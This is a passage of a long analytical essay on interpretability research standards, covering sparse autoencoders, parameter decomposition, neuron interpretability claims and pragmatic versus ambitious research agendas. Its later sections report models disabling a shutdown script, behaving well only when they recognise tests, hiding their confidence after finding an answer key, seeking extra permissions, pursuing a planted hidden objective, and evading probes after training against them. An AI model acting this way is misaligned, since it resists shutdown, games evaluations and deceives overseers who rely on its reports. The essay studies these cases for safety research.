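The last difference is that physicists had more time to study something that didn't change. Gravity stayed the same while they spent decades measuring pendulums, and during the 228 years between the *Principia* and general relativity. Companies replace their language models within months, so researchers may still be arguing about an explanation when hardly anyone uses the model it explains. Researchers might eventually meet a standard that nobody can meet today for neural networks in general, but perhaps not for the particular network that someone needed to understand.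 For their work to last, they have to find something that carries over to the next model, but even small networks trained on the same task can differ, as the two methods of modular addition show.

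## Have interpretability researchers raised their standards or only changed them?

In about fifteen years, interpretability researchers have moved from studying neurons to studying features, and some have moved on again. They usually moved because the old approach had run into problems, and it's less obvious what they gained each time. Physicists, by contrast, stopped asking what pushed the planets only after Newton's law had predicted things its rivals got wrong.

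A community raises its standard of explanation if its new test rejects some explanations that the old one accepted and accepts none that the old one rejected. It lowers the standard if the reverse is true. Often each test accepts some explanations that the other rejects, so the standard changes without rising or falling. For example, a community might switch from testing whether an explanation reproduces a behaviour to testing whether people can understand its parts. A list of attention heads can pass the first test but fail the second because no one knows what the heads do, while a feature with a clear name can pass the second but fail the first because it has no effect on the output.

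### Two waves and a crisis

Lee Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) gives a short history of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for a network's internal mechanisms. Researchers often call this branch pre-paradigmatic, meaning it doesn't yet have a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. Sharkey thinks it had one from the start, because it took nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older tradition of modelling the mind with networks.

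Some interpretability methods resemble older ones from neuroscience. Looking for the images that most excite a neuron goes back to experiments by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel in 1959, and ablation resembles burning or cooling part of a brain. Researchers in the two fields also reward similar results. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in 2021. Sharkey considers the inheritance unfortunate, since computational neuroscience hasn't made much progress. A commenter with a background in neuroscience replied that some of the parallels are superficial, because researchers in nearly every science turn things up or down to see what happens.

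Sharkey divides the history into waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people in machine learning doubted that neural networks contained any structure worth finding, so showing some was a contribution. Polysemantic neurons caused the first crisis. Neuroscientists could have warned about them, because they had been describing neurons with "mixed selectivity" since perhaps 1998. The second wave began in 2022 with superposition and then sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Neuroscientists had also used the basic technique behind SAEs in the 1990s. By 2025 the second wave was in crisis too. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature, features split and absorbed one another, and attempts to use them for practical tasks had mixed results.

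Researchers in the second wave did demand more in some respects. They scored whole dictionaries of features instead of displaying a few striking neurons, and they measured how much of a layer the features accounted for. But Sharkey points out that demonstrations of interesting structure still counted as contributions, and some of these didn't hold up when examined more closely. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

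Daniel Tan argued in 2024 that the field lacks good paradigms, and later repeated the point under Sharkey's post. Tan wanted a paradigm to explain the existing evidence well, apply to many seemingly different cases and give later researchers something to build on. Tan thought that superposition looked promising by these criteria and was probably right, but that nobody had ruled out the alternatives. Some SAE features made sense to people, but Tan considered this weak evidence because researchers could pick the ones that did. Tan and Sharkey disagree partly about words, because Sharkey doesn't claim that the paradigm is good.

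Another commenter made the more damaging criticism that mechanistic methods keep failing in the same ways as the older explanation methods their inventors wanted to distance themselves from. This criticism has some merit. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that a saliency map can look convincing even when the network's weights are random. Bricken and colleagues did try their SAE on a network with shuffled weights in 2023, but researchers were still getting surprising results from this comparison in 2025. If the field had raised its standard in 2018, every later method would have had to pass a random-weights test from the beginning.

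### Splitting the weights

Sharkey hopes that a third wave might grow out of parameter decomposition, which his team and others have been developing. An SAE splits up a network's activations. Parameter decomposition splits up its weights, into components that are each supposed to be one mechanism. There are infinitely many ways to do this, so the method looks for components that meet three requirements:

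1. They add up to the network's original weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. Each is as simple as possible.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows why all three are needed. Suppose its weights are (2, 1) for the first output and (1, 2) for the second. We can split it into component A, with weights (1.5, 1.5) for both outputs, and component B, with weights (0.5, −0.5) for the first and (−0.5, 0.5) for the second. On the input (1, 1), A gives (3, 3) and B gives (0, 0), so we could remove B without changing the output. On (1, −1), A gives (0, 0) and B gives (1, −1), so we could remove A instead.

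We could instead have made one component for the weights of each of the two outputs. These components also add up to the original layer, but each input would need both of them, so the second requirement favours A and B. A third requirement is necessary because keeping the whole layer as a single component would trivially satisfy the first two.

In theory, decomposing a network's weights into components avoids several of the problems with SAEs. An SAE's features can keep splitting because nothing limits the size of its dictionary, whereas components that must add up to a fixed set of weights can't keep becoming more numerous and specific. The approach also lets Sharkey define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, so he takes mechanisms to be more basic than features.

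Adam Shai doubted in the comments that Sharkey's method was very different from the second wave. He illustrated this by rewriting part of the post to advertise a new paradigm called "Activation Decomposition", which was the existing approach under another name. Sharkey answered that he hadn't called his method a paradigm, and that it should resemble the second wave because he designed it to solve that wave's problems.

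Other commenters asked what happens when a decomposition produces some components that people can explain and one large one that they can't. The components would still add up to the network, but much of the network would be unexplained, much like the error terms in an attribution graph, which preserve the output without explaining it. Someone else pointed out that two mechanisms might both need the full value of the same weight. In the small layer above, A and B split the weight of 2 into 1.5 and 0.5. If two mechanisms each needed the full 2, the method might have to merge them, and in the worst case it would return the whole network as one component.

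The requirement to account for every weight adds to what researchers asked of SAEs. However, a decomposition could meet all three requirements with components that nobody can describe, which a second-wave researcher would have counted as a failure. The standard has therefore changed in the sense above, and so far few explanations have had to meet the new one. Sharkey wrote in 2025 that the existing methods weren't scalable or robust enough to show that they solve these problems in practice. Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of Goodfire, the interpretability company where Sharkey works, has since proposed a more modest role for parameter decomposition. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he forecasts that no single tool will win, and suggests using parameter decomposition for attention and other methods for other parts of the network.

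### The neuron for cats and cars

Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the first wave, argued in October 2026 that its crisis had rested on a mistake. He was a co-author when Olah and colleagues made neuron 4e:55 of the image classifier InceptionV1 the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, because it responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he says that he and much of the field misread the neuron.

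He went back to a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, wondered for a few seconds what one thing they might share, and saw a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, a dobermann's face doesn't excite it.

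The bullet train is better evidence than the cats and cars, because Cammarata's explanation had to fit the cats and cars to be worth considering. It would be better still if he had predicted the response before seeing it. The work on curve detectors suggests also testing whether plain V shapes, drawn at various angles and sizes, excite the neuron as much as cats do. Cammarata amended the essay on 30 October to make clear that he still considers 4e:55 a detector of cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. This claim is more cautious than saying the neuron detects V shapes wherever they occur.

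Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity arises in a similar way, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things too. A neuron in a language model that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the combination arbitrary. Superposition would instead group unrelated things because they rarely occur at the same time.

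In a large language model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses containing base64. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the base64 and found words with "pr" in them. Translating the Bengali also led him back to "pr".

Researchers already knew that a neuron could be polysemantic without superposition. Lawrence Chan lists three ways this can happen in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*. In the simplest, a network has enough dimensions for its features, but the feature directions don't align with its neurons. Suppose it has two neurons and two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, yet both neurons change whenever either feature is active. Recursive generalization is another alternative of the kind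 Tan wanted researchers to rule out.

Cammarata offers an experiment as well as a new interpretation of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had made sense. He reports that after architectural improvements of the kind that help deep networks learn, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If the original network had represented several features with the same neuron because it had too few neurons, the improved network should have done so too, since it had no more neurons and the same training data. This is a good argument against superposition as the main cause in that layer, but it doesn't explain the original network's neurons, and someone still had to judge which neurons were easy to interpret.

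*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) seems to support the other side. Its SAEs, trained on the network's early layers, split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings and found curve detectors that filled gaps between the known ones. The two findings may be compatible, because they concern different layers. A curve at an angle between two detectors might also excite both, just as a reach that no single motor cortex neuron prefers can still be read from the activity of several. An SAE could then find a direction for the in-between curve even if the network had not packed unrelated features together.

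### From 1.7% to 90%

The figures for language models attracted more attention than the cat and car examples. The 1.7% figure comes from an OpenAI project in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 1.7% interpretable | About 70% have one main meaning | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, 2–4% not yet understood |
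| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Sample | All 307,200 | 500 at random | Preliminary audits |
| Explainer | GPT-4 | Cammarata, with current AI tools | Cammarata's team, with newer tools |
| Criterion | How well a description predicts activations, on the most generous measure | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the work is important but overhyped, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Even the 2023 figure of 1.7% depends heavily on the chosen score threshold. It represents about 5,200 neurons, but only roughly a fifth as many had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. HeadTopics notes that the Qwen figures also depend on thresholds.

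Both counts are for the same network, GPT-2 XL. The random choice of 500 neurons could explain little of the difference between them, since it would move a figure of 70% by about four points in either direction. But the explainer and the criterion both changed, and either change could account for much of the difference.

The count for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B also uses a different unit. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, studies a newer kind of neuron that multiplies two numbers. Before the multiplication, a function adjusts one of them, the gate, bringing it close to zero if it is strongly negative. The function lowers a gate of 3 only slightly, so the neuron's activation is about 5.7 if the other number is 2 and about −5.7 if it is −2. The activation of a GPT-2 XL neuron can hardly go below zero, so it lacks the negative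 end, or pole, that the newer neurons have.

Suppose one of these neurons responds to tax law at its positive pole and to football at its negative pole. A researcher counting poles would record two units with one job each, while one counting neurons would record a single unit with two unrelated jobs. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, then 10–20% of neurons have at least one such pole, depending on how often both poles of the same neuron lack one. The other 80–90% could still include neurons whose two poles have unrelated jobs. Counting poles is reasonable if the rest of the network treats the two poles differently, but it makes the figure larger.

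The word "related" matters even more. Under the 2023 procedure, a description that mentioned only "iy" would have scored lower whenever the neuron responded to "do it yourself". Under the new criterion, the same neuron has one main function and a related one. Cammarata defends this by saying that the meanings are grouped because they are similar from the network's point of view, so a neuron with two or three of them is still one neuron. He may be right, but researchers can nearly always find some relation between two things if they look for long enough. One of his examples is a neuron for the sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. A description that specific could be an impressive discovery or a summary of the few passages somebody happened to read, and researchers can only find out by testing it on new passages.

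### Trying each criterion on the other's results

There is a straightforward way to find out how much of the increase is progress. Researchers can apply the new criterion to the old descriptions, and the old criterion to the new descriptions. Let A be the descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons from 2023 and B the ones from 2026, and let old( ) and new( ) be the share of neurons whose descriptions pass each criterion. Then

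new(B) − old(A) = [new(B) − new(A)] + [new(A) − old(A)].

The left side is the reported increase, 70 − 1.7 = 68.3 points. The first bracket is the improvement in the descriptions, measured by a single criterion. The second bracket is how much the old descriptions' score rises only because the criterion changed.

Suppose 50% of the 2023 descriptions would meet the new criterion. Better descriptions would then account for 20 points of the reported 68.3-point increase, and the change in criterion for the other 48.3, so most of the increase would come from a looser standard. If only 5% would meet it, better descriptions would account for 65 points and the change in criterion for 3.3, so most of the same increase would be progress.

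The reverse comparison, old(B) − old(A), measures how much better the new descriptions are by the standard of 2023. The two results can differ because a description such as "V shapes" might capture what a neuron's inputs have in common but predict the exact strength of its response badly. An improvement under both criteria would be hard to dismiss, but if the new descriptions did better only under the new one, critics could fairly say that Cammarata had only changed the standard.

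Nobody seems to have published new(A). It should take little work, because OpenAI released the 2023 descriptions, and raters could judge old and new ones without knowing which were which. Tigges and colleagues come closer to the other half of the test. They conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. Like the 2023 project, they simulate a neuron's activations from its description in one of their evaluations. They also test whether a description can be used to detect when a neuron is active and to write inputs that activate it. These are much better tests than whether a description sounds right, but they concern the newer kind of neuron, which has no 2023 descriptions for comparison.

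They also include random directions as baselines. That matters because a neuron is only one direction among many in its layer's activation space. If random directions had equally good descriptions, good descriptions of neurons would show that the explainer was skilful, not that neurons are special.

Weak activations need the same care, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when weak activations are ignored. Researchers can justify ignoring them if the model works as before once they are removed, and Tigges and colleagues study the effect of thinning out activations by strength. Otherwise, raising the cut-off for activation strength could make neurons look more monosemantic without improving our understanding of them.

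Older results could also serve as test cases. One neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model responded to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Recursive generalization would gain a lot of support if someone found a single function that covered all four and used it to predict correctly what else the neuron responds to. Failure would suggest that Cammarata's account has a limit, but it wouldn't refute him, because he thinks bigger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, and this model had only 512 neurons.

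The clearest cases of a raised standard are those in which researchers applied a new test to an explanation that was already accepted. The standard account of induction heads did badly on causal scrubbing, a new criterion, and the method's inventors then improved the account. Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps that people already trusted, and some of them failed. By contrast, when researchers moved from neurons to features, and some of them later moved on to weights, they mostly applied new tests to new units of analysis.

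### Understanding neurons and understanding models

The first reactions to the essay differed by profession. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that people might remember it as "a major moment in scientific history". Mowshowitz quoted someone who complained that half of his timeline was people from OpenAI outside interpretability hailing the second coming of Christ, while interpretability researchers said the post was fine. Dean Ball was also enthusiastic, but in *The Beauty of Something Grown* he acknowledged that Cammarata might be wrong, or right about the finding and wrong about what it means.

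Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. The two-way comparison could largely settle this objection to Cammarata's criterion.

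His other objection would apply even if every label were correct. Hindustan Times reports his worry that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and researchers couldn't tell this from what each neuron responds to on its own.

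Researchers can understand a high share of neurons but a low share of behaviours. Suppose a behaviour depends on 20 neuron poles, and researchers have a 90% chance of understanding each one. If the gaps are independent, the chance of understanding all 20 is only about 12% (0.9²⁰). Counting the 7% of poles with two related jobs as understood raises the chance to 97% for each pole and about 54% for all 20. The gaps probably aren't independent, and an explanation may not need every pole. But even if researchers understood all 20, they would still have to explain how the poles work together.

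Cammarata answers that understanding compounds, as in a crossword, where each word filled in limits what the others can be. A wrong label for one neuron should then conflict with the labels of the neurons connected to it, so a nearly complete map might be easier to check than an isolated piece. This is plausible, and Tigges and colleagues make a start by examining neurons as parts of small circuits. But a crossword is designed to have one solution, whereas Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of consistent readings of a network with six hidden neurons. Consistency between labels may therefore not be enough to show that they are right.

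Other critics were blunter. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models. His figure doesn't contradict the 90%, because a neuron can have a good label while almost everything the network does with it remains unexplained. The essay is less open to the charge of being only a hunch now that its companion paper, published on 10 November, includes tests that others can repeat. The essay and the paper come from the same company, so it would be valuable for outsiders to repeat those tests.

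Cammarata argues that researchers should at least include a network's own neurons among the things they study, and the evidence supports this claim well. He also suggests that doing so might be most of what interpretability needs, but he calls this highly speculative.

### How methods choose the questions

A successful method also affects which behaviours researchers try to explain. Sharkey suspects that neuroscientists focus on the activity of neurons partly because the strength of biological synapses is so hard to measure. Interpretability researchers adopted this emphasis on activations even though they can easily read the exact values of the corresponding weights in an artificial network, so they may have inherited a limitation of neuroscientists' measuring tools.

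Some problems exist only because of a method. The penalty used in training an SAE makes it underestimate how strongly features activate, a problem known as shrinkage, and Sharkey recalls a flurry of papers trying to fix it. Fixing it was worthwhile for anyone who used SAEs, but it didn't explain anything that a language model does.

Selection can also make a method seem to improve. Suppose a method explains 25 of 100 behaviours, about the rate that Lindsey and colleagues estimated for their attribution graphs. Researchers notice what the successes have in common, choose 30 similar behaviours for the next study, and explain 24 of them. The success rate rises from 25% to 80% with no change in the method. Wang and colleagues had good reasons to choose sentences like the one about Mary and John, which have a clear right answer and an obvious way to measure it. But those qualities also make such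 sentences a poor sample of what a language model does.

Drawing 500 neurons at random, as Cammarata did for GPT-2 XL, avoids this kind of selection among neurons, but researchers have still chosen to study neurons rather than other parts of the model. The neurons in these counts belong to the MLP layers, while the circuit for Mary and John consists entirely of attention heads. Researchers could therefore label every neuron in GPT-2 small without learning how the model moves the right name to the end of the sentence.

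People usually want to know about something like deception, but Cammarata advises against looking for it directly. He thinks "deception" is a useful first idea, but that deceptive behaviour probably arises from many smaller parts that nobody will recognise without first mapping the network around them. Mapping the network first would free researchers from studying only the behaviours that suit their methods. It would also make the unexplained 2–4% of neuron poles more important than the percentage suggests, because a random sample gives a pole for "diy" the same weight as a pole that contributes to deception.

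## Is an explanation good enough if it is useful?

Mapping a whole network may take many years, and some researchers who once worked towards that goal no longer think they need to. They judge a method by whether it helps with a task that matters for other reasons, such as catching harmful requests, and they use a complex method only after simple ones have failed. An SAE meets this pragmatic standard only if it helps somebody do something better than they could without it, however clear the names of its features are.

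### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Probes offered an obvious test of usefulness. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may pick up accidents of its training data along with the property it is supposed to detect. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to do this. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets, each of which poses a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline made the front page.

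They used activations from Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they found the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared this approach with five ordinary methods that worked directly on the activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

Anyone who tries enough SAEs will find one that wins on some dataset by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on a validation set, and then tests it on new examples. They compared the practitioner's results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result would get slightly worse.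 SAE probes also didn't help on average when examples were scarce or one answer was much more common than the other, and they didn't beat logistic regression when some of the training labels were wrong.

Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in 2024, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. When they copied Anthropic's procedure, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%, but the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token. When the comparison included a probe that learns which tokens to read, the SAE share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues recall repeatedly being misled by promising results, then seeing the advantage disappear when they found a strong baseline.

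Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a single task with obvious practical value, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wordings that trick a model into complying. Some of the harmless prompts contained harmful-looking text but asked only for something like its word count. The final test used prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and different harmless requests.

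Smith and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

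Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations, the probe's score fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on new ones. They also suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no short list of features for it. The result is therefore stronger evidence that SAEs are unsuited to this task than that their features are false.

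SAEs were useful for checking the data. A feature that seemed to respond to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such clues before the comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe as well. They still decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

### What the pragmatic standard requires

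In December 2025 the same team set out a general policy in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks, though it still wanted some researchers to try. One reason was that newer models do things worth investigating now, such as recognising when somebody is testing them. The team was also disappointed that SAEs still reconstructed activations with large errors, and that interventions were hard to interpret because other components often compensated when researchers disabled one.

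The team also regretted measuring progress by how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. It had spent much of 2024 trying to improve that accuracy without knowing how much anybody needed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a good reason to distrust that measure. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

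Google DeepMind's remedy is to start from a goal for future systems and choose a proxy task that can be measured on today's models, where success would be evidence of progress towards that goal. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future models, the proxy task might be to find an aim that other researchers have planted in a current one. Researchers would then try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning.

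The team's own example concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was solving maths problems in a simulated computer terminal. The instructions said that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This looks like an instinct for self-preservation. But when the researchers read the model's reasoning, it seemed to be confused about which of two conflicting instructions mattered more. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model always complied. Nobody had to look at an activation. (Other researchers found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not apply to them.)

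Google DeepMind still counts this as understanding, because the explanation predicted the effect of a specific change. In another project the team supervised, researchers suspected that training a model to reason mostly teaches it when to use skills it already has, such as backtracking after a mistake. They generated the answers with the original model and used the trained one only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance.

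The team adds that a prediction should be about more than the method's own concepts. Learning that a certain direction makes a model blackmail people more often impresses it more than learning that a feature with a suitable label has some causal effect. This standard is close to Woodward's requirement that we be able to tell from an explanation what would have been different if something else had changed. It is also stricter than the word "useful" suggests, because a method can be useful without anybody understanding why it works.

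### Detecting, changing and explaining

The hidden-aim task comes from a blind auditing game. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score highly with the systems that grade answers during training, including exploiting those systems' known errors. Four teams who knew nothing about this objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using methods that included SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it.

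This is a fair test of understanding, since the organisers knew the right answer. The successful teams explained what the model was trying to achieve, which is the highest of Marr's levels, but not how it did so. The game is weaker evidence for the value of looking inside networks. The three successful teams had the training data as well as the model's weights, and Google DeepMind points out that the data included some obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Such documents might not be available for a model that had acquired a hidden aim by accident.

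Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used evidence from the model's internals to assess it. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for awareness of being tested, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better here than this simple method, despite all the work on them.

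Subtracting the direction changed the model's behaviour and showed that the 0% figure was unreliable. It didn't explain why the model misbehaves when it does, and Google DeepMind describes the work as using a model's internals without interpreting them. The direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case removing it caused the misconduct rather than revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts this but accepts that researchers need to check. It reports that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it blackmail anyone. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model would misbehave 8% of the time if it believed nobody was testing it.

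By 2026 Anthropic was using several such methods in its system cards, the documents that it publishes about new models' abilities and risks. Astral Codex Ten describes the card for Claude Mythos Preview, which included these:

| Method | Finding | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for awareness of being tested | The model recognised tests 8–17% of the time | Detected a state |
| Suppressing that awareness | Somewhat more cooperation with harmful instructions, but little effect on deception or power-seeking | Changed behaviour |
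| SAE features, recorded while the model tried to gain extra permissions on its computer | Features for security risks, unsafe patterns and persistence after failure were active | Suggested an explanation |
| Activation verbaliser, a second model that describes activations in English | After finding an answer key, the model planned to sound unsure so as not to look suspicious | Suggested an explanation |

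The SAE case shows how easily somebody could misread a feature. When Anthropic blocked the features for security risks and unsafe patterns, which would be a natural response to the model's risky behaviour, the model became more aggressive. The features had apparently been part of reasoning like "this is risky, so I shouldn't do it".

The verbaliser's description was consistent with the model's later output, a correct answer with low stated confidence. But these verbalisers tend to guess when they lack information, and a good guess would also be a plausible motive that fits the output. To support the explanation properly, researchers would need to change the supposed motive and see whether the model's stated confidence changed too.

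### The case for understanding the whole network

People who still want to reverse-engineer networks mostly want to rule out certain behaviours. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Chris Olah and colleagues at Anthropic hoped that a complete list of a model's features might let researchers say that the model would never deliberately deceive anyone. A probe can't support that claim, because it finds only what someone has trained it to find. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that it would be unacceptable for people not to understand how very powerful AI systems work. He aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, so he too justified understanding partly by its use.

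Leo Gao, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's sparse models, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) within days of Google DeepMind's statement. Gao compares pragmatic methods to fixing software by switching settings on and off until it works. This gives no idea when the fix will fail, while understanding the fault often makes it possible to tell which changes would bring it back. He also denies that ambitious work lacks feedback, since researchers could replace a network's activations with the ones their explanations predict, or apply causal scrubbing, and see how well the network still works. By his account, the strongest tests of this kind give every existing method a score of zero. He sees that as a reason to keep working towards them, though he admits that few people want to publish a paper in which a stricter test makes their results look no better.

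A commenter on Google DeepMind's statement objected more generally that important discoveries rarely have a foreseeable use. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. This is a good argument against choosing research by its expected impact. It is weaker against proxy tasks, because Newton could test his theory in many other ways, such as on pendulums and moons, long before anyone used it to launch a satellite. The team replies in its statement that some people should follow their curiosity, but that too many already do.

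Joshi and colleagues object to inferring success at the real goal from success on a proxy. Success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail elsewhere. Kantamneni and colleagues found an example in an SAE feature that appeared to detect whether a sentence mentions a living room. It scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations of them, because it doesn't respond to the French phrase. The English test couldn't show whether the feature detects any mention of a living room or only the English words.

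Google DeepMind might answer that this is why it tells researchers to test their methods on different kinds of data. Its own example is a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". But nobody can test a method on models that don't exist yet. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state what must stay the same for a method to keep working, so that people know what to check. Somebody still has to check it, but this is better than just hoping the method still works.

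Training a model against a detector can also make the detector stop working. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe finds a certain concept, the model may learn to store the concept in a form that the probe misses. The model's score on the proxy task would then improve while the problem remained.

### Is there a short explanation to find?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that anyone will get the understanding Gao wants. They argue that complex systems often don't have compact mechanistic explanations, and that researchers would do better to study networks at a higher level, as meteorologists study weather without tracking every molecule.

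A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A long book contains about one megabyte of text, so a book-length explanation would have to be 200,000 times smaller than the model. The network that does modular addition could be summarized very briefly because its task has a short formula, but language has no such formula, and a model that can reproduce thousands of unrelated facts has to store them.

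An explanation doesn't have to repeat everything it explains. A list of the world's capitals can't be shortened much, but an explanation of how a model looks one up might fit on a page. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is a strong objection to the hope of understanding every detail of a model, but a weaker one to explaining one behaviour at a time.

Even one behaviour may be too much to explain completely. A commenter on Gao's post pointed out that being certain of the answer to a single question about a model requires showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network changes it. The commenter couldn't see why Gao called his approach ambitious if he would settle for good but imperfect answers. Google DeepMind suspects that networks have some clear structure that drives most of what matters, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Its successes have come from the clear structure. Whether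 explaining that structure is enough depends on whether dangerous behaviour ever comes from the tail, which nobody knows.

### Useful for the wrong reason

Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether a useful theory must also be true. In an unsigned preface to Copernicus's 1543 book on the motions of the planets, Andreas Osiander wrote that its hypotheses needn't be true or even probable, as long as the calculations matched the observations. Instrumentalists take this view of scientific theories in general. Realists think that successful theories are at least roughly true, and Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that their success would otherwise be a miracle. Larry Laudan replied in 1981 with a list of successful theories that turned out to be false. Maxwell's mechanical model of the ether would be a good candidate for such a list.

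Bas van Fraassen took a position between them in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He held that science aims for theories that are right about everything observable, and that scientists can accept such a theory without believing what it says about unobservable things. A neural network's activations are observable, so a theory that met this standard would have to be right about what happens inside the network as well as about its outputs. His view therefore gives the pragmatists less support than it seems to. Success on one task falls far short of his standard, and an instrumentalist could reasonably ask for more.

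Kantamneni and colleagues found a case that shows why. In one of their datasets, a single SAE feature could tell texts written by people from texts written by ChatGPT with a score of 0.82. The feature responds mainly to full stops and other punctuation, rather than to ChatGPT's writing style. In this dataset, ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and people's texts were more likely to end in a space.

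A detector that only checks for a final full stop scores

½ + (p − q)/2,

where p is the share of ChatGPT's texts that end in one and q is the share of people's texts that do. If p were 90% and q were 26%, the score would be 0.5 + 0.64/2 = 0.82. Now suppose a university uses this detector on essays that all end in a full stop. Both shares become 100%, and the score falls to 0.5, which is guessing. The detector would also accuse every student.

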